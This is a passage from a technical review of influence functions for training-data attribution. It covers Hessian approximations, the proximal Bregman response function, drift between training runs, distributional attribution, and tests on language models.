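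Zhang and Zhang studied two-layer networks, trained only the first layer, and used squared loss. Their penalty pulled the parameters towards their starting values instead of towards zero. Their theory therefore doesn't cover the effect of depth, and it only indirectly supports the effect of weight decay in networks such as ResNet-50.

### How much of the error comes from the calculation?

The low correlations in larger networks could also reflect errors in the approximate solver. Two papers from 2025 examined the benefit of more accurate calculations, using a test other than leave-one-out retraining.

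To compute the linear datamodeling score, researchers train several models with different random seeds on each of 100 random subsets containing half of the training data. They predict the result for each subset by adding up the influence scores of its examples. The score is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the average outcomes across seeds. Averaging reduces the noise, but removing half the data is a much larger change than removing one example.

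The experiments in *Better Hessians Matter* used small networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, with 5,000 retrained models for each setting. They started with the exact Hessian and introduced four common simplifications in turn:

1. The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, but ignores the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters.
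2. The block-diagonal approximation ignores interactions between layers.
3. EK-FAC approximates each layer's block using two smaller matrices, then corrects the curvature along each of the resulting directions.
4. K-FAC leaves out that correction.

For a network with eight layers after 100 passes through the data, the simplifications contributed as follows:

| Simplification | Share of the added calculation error | Share of the lost score |
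|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 3% | 19% |
| Block-diagonal | 13% | 26% |
| EK-FAC | 27% | 30% |
| K-FAC | 58% | 24% |

Better approximations generally gave better scores, but the size of a calculation error was a poor guide to how much it lowered the score. After only ten passes, the Gauss-Newton step accounted for 3.5% of the added error but 72% of the lost score. These percentages are shares of the gap between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. They don't measure how far the exact Hessian was from a perfect score, and they can't be applied directly to the results of Basu and colleagues, who used a stochastic solver instead.

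Scores fell as depth increased from one layer to four and eight with every method, including the exact Hessian. Changing the width from 32 to 128 units had a smaller effect. The drop with depth is independent evidence that depth can matter even when the Hessian is exact. However, the networks had no weight decay, and all were trained for the same number of passes through the data, so the deeper ones may have been further from convergence. The calculation also discarded directions with very low curvature to make the Hessian invertible.

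Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found that leaving out those directions lowered the scores on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The solver that Basu and colleagues used converges slowly in these directions. Stopping it after J steps of size α is roughly equivalent to adding damping of 1/(αJ), so 1,000 steps of size 0.1 add damping of 0.01 that the user never chose. This damping could have caused some of the low correlations for large networks in the original study.

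Wang and colleagues reduced the problem with a method called ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC solution and improves it iteratively. It also uses EK-FAC to rescale the steps so that low-curvature directions converge faster. ASTRA usually took fewer than 200 iterations, whereas the ordinary solver can take thousands. It scored about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging its estimates over several trained models often raised the score to 0.6.

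The improvement was especially large for ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, trained on 3,072 images from CIFAR-10. EK-FAC scored 0.25, while ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6, though some of that gain may come from the averaging. The result still shows that much of the reason for a low score in a convolutional network can be the way influence is calculated, and that influence functions can retain substantial predictive power in such a network.

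A score of 0.6 still leaves considerable disagreement with retraining. On FashionMNIST, averaging over models raised the score much more than the better solver did for a single model. Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness in training may be the main obstacle there. If so, a more accurate inverse-Hessian-vector product for one trained model would not remove it.

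## If influence functions do not predict retraining, what do they predict?

Calculating influence estimates more accurately closes only part of the gap between them and the results of retraining. Bae and colleagues accepted that the two often disagree in neural networks and looked for a quantity that the estimates do match.

### Five sources of mismatch

They moved from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, and measured the difference that each step makes:

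1. The warm-start gap is the difference between cold-start and warm-start retraining.
2. The proximity gap comes from adding a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which is what damping amounts to.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss, which an unfinished model can still lower, with a loss that the current parameters already minimize.
4. The linearization error comes from replacing the response to a removal with a straight line.
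5. The solver error comes from approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

Bae and colleagues reserve the word "error" for linearization and the solver, because the three gaps separate different questions. For each network they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. Each warm-start run lasted half as long as the original training. They then measured the average distance between the outputs of successive versions of the network on the training data:

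| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP), MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small Transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

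The gaps are mostly much larger than the errors, although AlexNet's proximity gap is smaller than its solver error. But these distances don't measure how accurate the estimates are. Much of the non-convergence gap comes from extra training rather than from removing an example. The effect of removing one example may also be as small as a linearization error of 0.001, so that error could matter even though it is far smaller than a gap of 4.940.

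### The proximal Bregman response function

Crossing the three gaps leads to the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write θˢ for the trained parameters, f(θ, x) for the network's output on input x, and λ for the damping. The PBRF for removing example z is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalizes changes in the predictions on the training data. D is the Bregman divergence, the height of the loss above its tangent at the old prediction. If ℓ(y) is the loss for output y, and yˢ is the old output, then

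D(y, yˢ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yˢ) − ∇ℓ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

For the squared error ½(y − t)², the first term becomes ½(y − yˢ)², which depends only on the change in the prediction and not on the correct answer t. The second term has a minus sign, so minimizing the whole expression pushes the loss on z up. The third term keeps the parameters close to θˢ. Without the second term, θˢ would be the minimum even if training had stopped early, so any movement away from it is a response to z.

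If training in the earlier regression with targets 1, 1 and 2 stops early at θ = 0.5, retraining from there without the third point raises the parameter by 0.5, to 1. Removing the largest target should lower it, but the retraining also finishes the original training. With no damping, the PBRF is −0.25, a fall of 0.75, and the influence function estimates a fall of 0.5. Both have the right sign, and the difference between them is the linearization error. Neither equals the effect of removal on a fully trained model, which is a fall of 0.333.

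### How well the estimates match each target

Bae and colleagues compared estimated changes in test loss with three kinds of ground truth on a tenth of MNIST. The Spearman correlations were:

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
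| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

An appendix gives 0.91 instead of 0.99 for what appears to be the same MLP comparison. With 20 removals, the correlation between two unrelated orderings falls between about −0.45 and 0.45 in 95% of cases. All the cold-start values are within that range, while all the PBRF values are outside it, though LeNet's is only just outside.

The comparison confirms the mismatch that Basu and colleagues reported, but under harder conditions. It uses random examples, which have smaller effects than the most influential ones, and longer retraining, which gives the model more time to change for other reasons.

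In another appendix experiment, Bae and colleagues separated out the effect of the extra training. They continued training once with the full dataset and once without the example, and used the difference between the two results. For the MLP on MNIST, this raised the Spearman correlation from −0.14 to 0.53, compared with 0.81 for the PBRF. They used the ordinary Hessian for this comparison and the Gauss-Newton approximation for the table. So a good part of the disagreement with warm starts, which Epifano and colleagues also criticized as a ground truth, came from the extra training rather than from removing the example.

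They varied this MLP from 16 to 8,192 units wide and from 1 to 15 layers deep, and found smaller linearization error in wider networks and no strong effect of depth. More weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy, in line with the original claim about regularization. More damping reduced the solver and linearization errors but widened the proximity gap, so the influence estimate more accurately approximates a quantity that is further from the result of retraining.

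### Which uses need the true effect of removal?

The damped influence function with the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the linear approximation to the PBRF, so high agreement between the two is less surprising than it looks. The agreement shows that the linear approximation and the solver work well. Whether the PBRF is worth knowing is a separate question that depends on the use.

Finding mislabelled data doesn't require predicting the effect of retraining, since a person can inspect each candidate. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of their MNIST examples and ranked every example by its influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking found over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions performed similarly. Their only baseline was checking examples at random, so the experiment doesn't show an advantage over simpler rankings, such as sorting by loss.

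Other uses do depend on what happens after retraining. The effect of removing data matters for checking whether a model would still make a decision without a certain person's data, paying data owners according to what their data contributed, and choosing which data to leave out of the next training run. Bae and colleagues include data poisoning among the uses that the PBRF can serve, but if the victim trains from scratch, the attacker needs the poisoned examples to work in that training run. For all these uses, predicting the PBRF instead of the result of retraining leaves the original problem unsolved.

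### Training runs that drift apart

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) showed in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that the influence function formula doesn't need convexity. The usual derivation assumes it, so a lack of convexity was an obvious possible explanation for the failure to predict retraining. If the Hessian at the trained parameters has no zero eigenvalues, a small change in an example's weight smoothly moves the nearby point where the gradient is zero, and the influence function gives the rate. For example, in the model that predicts ab with weight decay, the formula describes how the minimum at a = b ≈ 0.95 shifts, whether or not there is another one at −0.95. If some eigenvalues are zero, Schioppa and colleagues hold the parameters fixed in those directions.

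However, retraining is not guaranteed to end at the shifted point. If two training runs start from the same parameters but give one example slightly different weights, each gradient step of size η multiplies the distance between the runs along a direction with curvature h by about 1 − ηh. With a step size of 0.1, 50 steps shrink an initial distance to 0.5% of its size if the curvature is 1, but increase it 117-fold if the curvature is −1. Convexity therefore still affects whether retraining matches the prediction, even though the formula does not require it.

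Schioppa and colleagues proved a general limit on the drift. If the weight changes by ε and the step sizes add up to S, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

CεS(1 + e^(2AS)),

where C and A depend on how strongly the gradients respond to the change in weight and to the parameters. The bound allows exponential growth but doesn't require it, so they measured the drift in two models. One was BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and the other was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Both runs in each comparison used the same batches in the same order. When 16 training examples received extra weight, the distance did grow exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly.

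Schioppa and colleagues then tested how long influence scores remain useful. Starting from a saved model, they continued training with slightly less weight on one of 32 training examples. They compared the losses on 16 test examples with those from an otherwise identical run, to cancel out the effect of extra training. For BERT, the correlation between the scores and the differences in loss was high after a few steps, but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of reweighting an example over only a limited number of further training steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them.

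How soon the predictions fail must depend on the network. The small MNIST network of Basu and colleagues still gave a correlation of 0.92 for one test point after 30,000 steps of retraining, perhaps because weight decay kept its runs close together.

A few training steps are enough to correct some mistakes. Schioppa and colleagues took examples that supported a wrong prediction, relabelled them with the answer they wanted, and trained on them for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this corrected far more mistakes than using random examples with the same original label. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

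### A distribution of models

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) still try to predict the effect of removing a training example, but on the distribution of models that training can produce rather than on one particular model. Training is partly random, so each run draws a model from this distribution. One can train several models on the full data, add the estimated parameter change (1/n)H⁻¹g to each, and treat the results as a sample of models trained without the example. This sample may differ from the original models in its average prediction, its spread, or both.

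Their first argument for using influence functions this way follows the effect of an example through training. Let r be the rate at which the current parameters change as the example loses weight. With small training steps, r follows approximately

dr/dt = −Hr + g,

where H and g are the Hessian and the example's gradient at the current parameters. Once these settle, r stops changing when Hr = g, which gives r = H⁻¹g, the influence function. Along a direction with positive curvature h, r settles at g/h. If h is zero, r keeps growing unless g is zero too, and if h is negative it diverges.

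The theorem's assumptions rule out the bad cases without requiring convexity:

- Training ends at a local minimum, and nearby paths of steepest descent converge to minima quickly enough.
- The step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that training doesn't stall.
- The removed example's gradient has no component along flat directions at the minima.
- Curvatures at the minima that aren't zero stay above some positive number.
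- The loss is smooth, and both the parameters and r stay bounded.

Under these conditions, r converges to the influence function plus an unknown component along flat directions. The influence function here is computed with a pseudoinverse that leaves those directions out. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the unknown component hardly affected the predictions. Influence estimates were compared with estimates made by following r through training, and the correlation between them reached about 0.9 late in training.

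A second theorem assumes that trained models follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters become exponentially less likely as their loss rises. In the limit where this distribution concentrates on the lowest losses, influence functions give the best small shift towards the distribution for the reweighted data. One of the theorem's conditions is that the removed example has the same loss at every global minimum.

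The drift in BERT and the ResNet is consistent with both theorems. The first theorem assumes that r stays bounded and that training converges to a minimum, but both assumptions may fail when a network is trained for a fixed time with large steps.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy", and that description fits the ImageNet ground truth of Basu and colleagues. In the concrete-strength network, the predicted and actual effects of removing single training examples were almost uncorrelated when each came from a single training run. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged over hundreds of random seeds, the correlation approached 0.9.

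That result is good evidence that removing one example can have a predictable average effect. But the predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which follows r through training and takes more computation than influence functions, so the result doesn't directly support influence functions. Nobody has shown the same for a network like ResNet-50, where hundreds of retrainings per example would take a great deal of computation. In a related benchmark that removed a tenth of the data at a time, only unrolled differentiation captured changes in the spread of the predictions.

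### Language models

Repeated retraining is impractical for large language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues instead took the PBRF as their target and applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. This made influence functions usable at that scale, but did not settle whether the model had learned the behaviour in question from the highest-scoring text.

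Sindlinger and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on models small enough to train twice. They chose a property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"), and trained one model on all the text and another on the same text with every sentence that had the property removed. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each item they ranked about five million training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than an incorrect counterpart ("The boy hurt herself"), and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

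In most settings, sentences with the property scored higher on average than other sentences. The ten highest-scoring sentences were more mixed. In the largest model trained on general text, the best influence method reached 86% for quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars"). It reached at most 51% for question structure and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative context, and 30% for reflexives. For facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, the best figures were 35% in that model and 26% in one trained on Wikipedia.

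Keyword search, which ranks sentences by the words they share with the test item, scored 100% for reflexives and matched the best influence method for question structure. It did worse on everything else, but the comparison on facts put it at a disadvantage because subtracting the score for a wrong answer removes the words the two statements share, leaving only the answer to search for. Keyword search improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct statement alone.

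Many of the sentences without the target property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten results under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

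The experiment removes every sentence that has a property, rather than a single highly ranked sentence, so it doesn't measure leave-one-out accuracy. A sentence's effect on the model could be large or negligible whether or not it has the property, so the percentages are not error rates for predicted removal effects. The effect of removing a sentence also depends on the size of its gradient, which scaling discards. The results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much the rankings would change if the same model were trained again.
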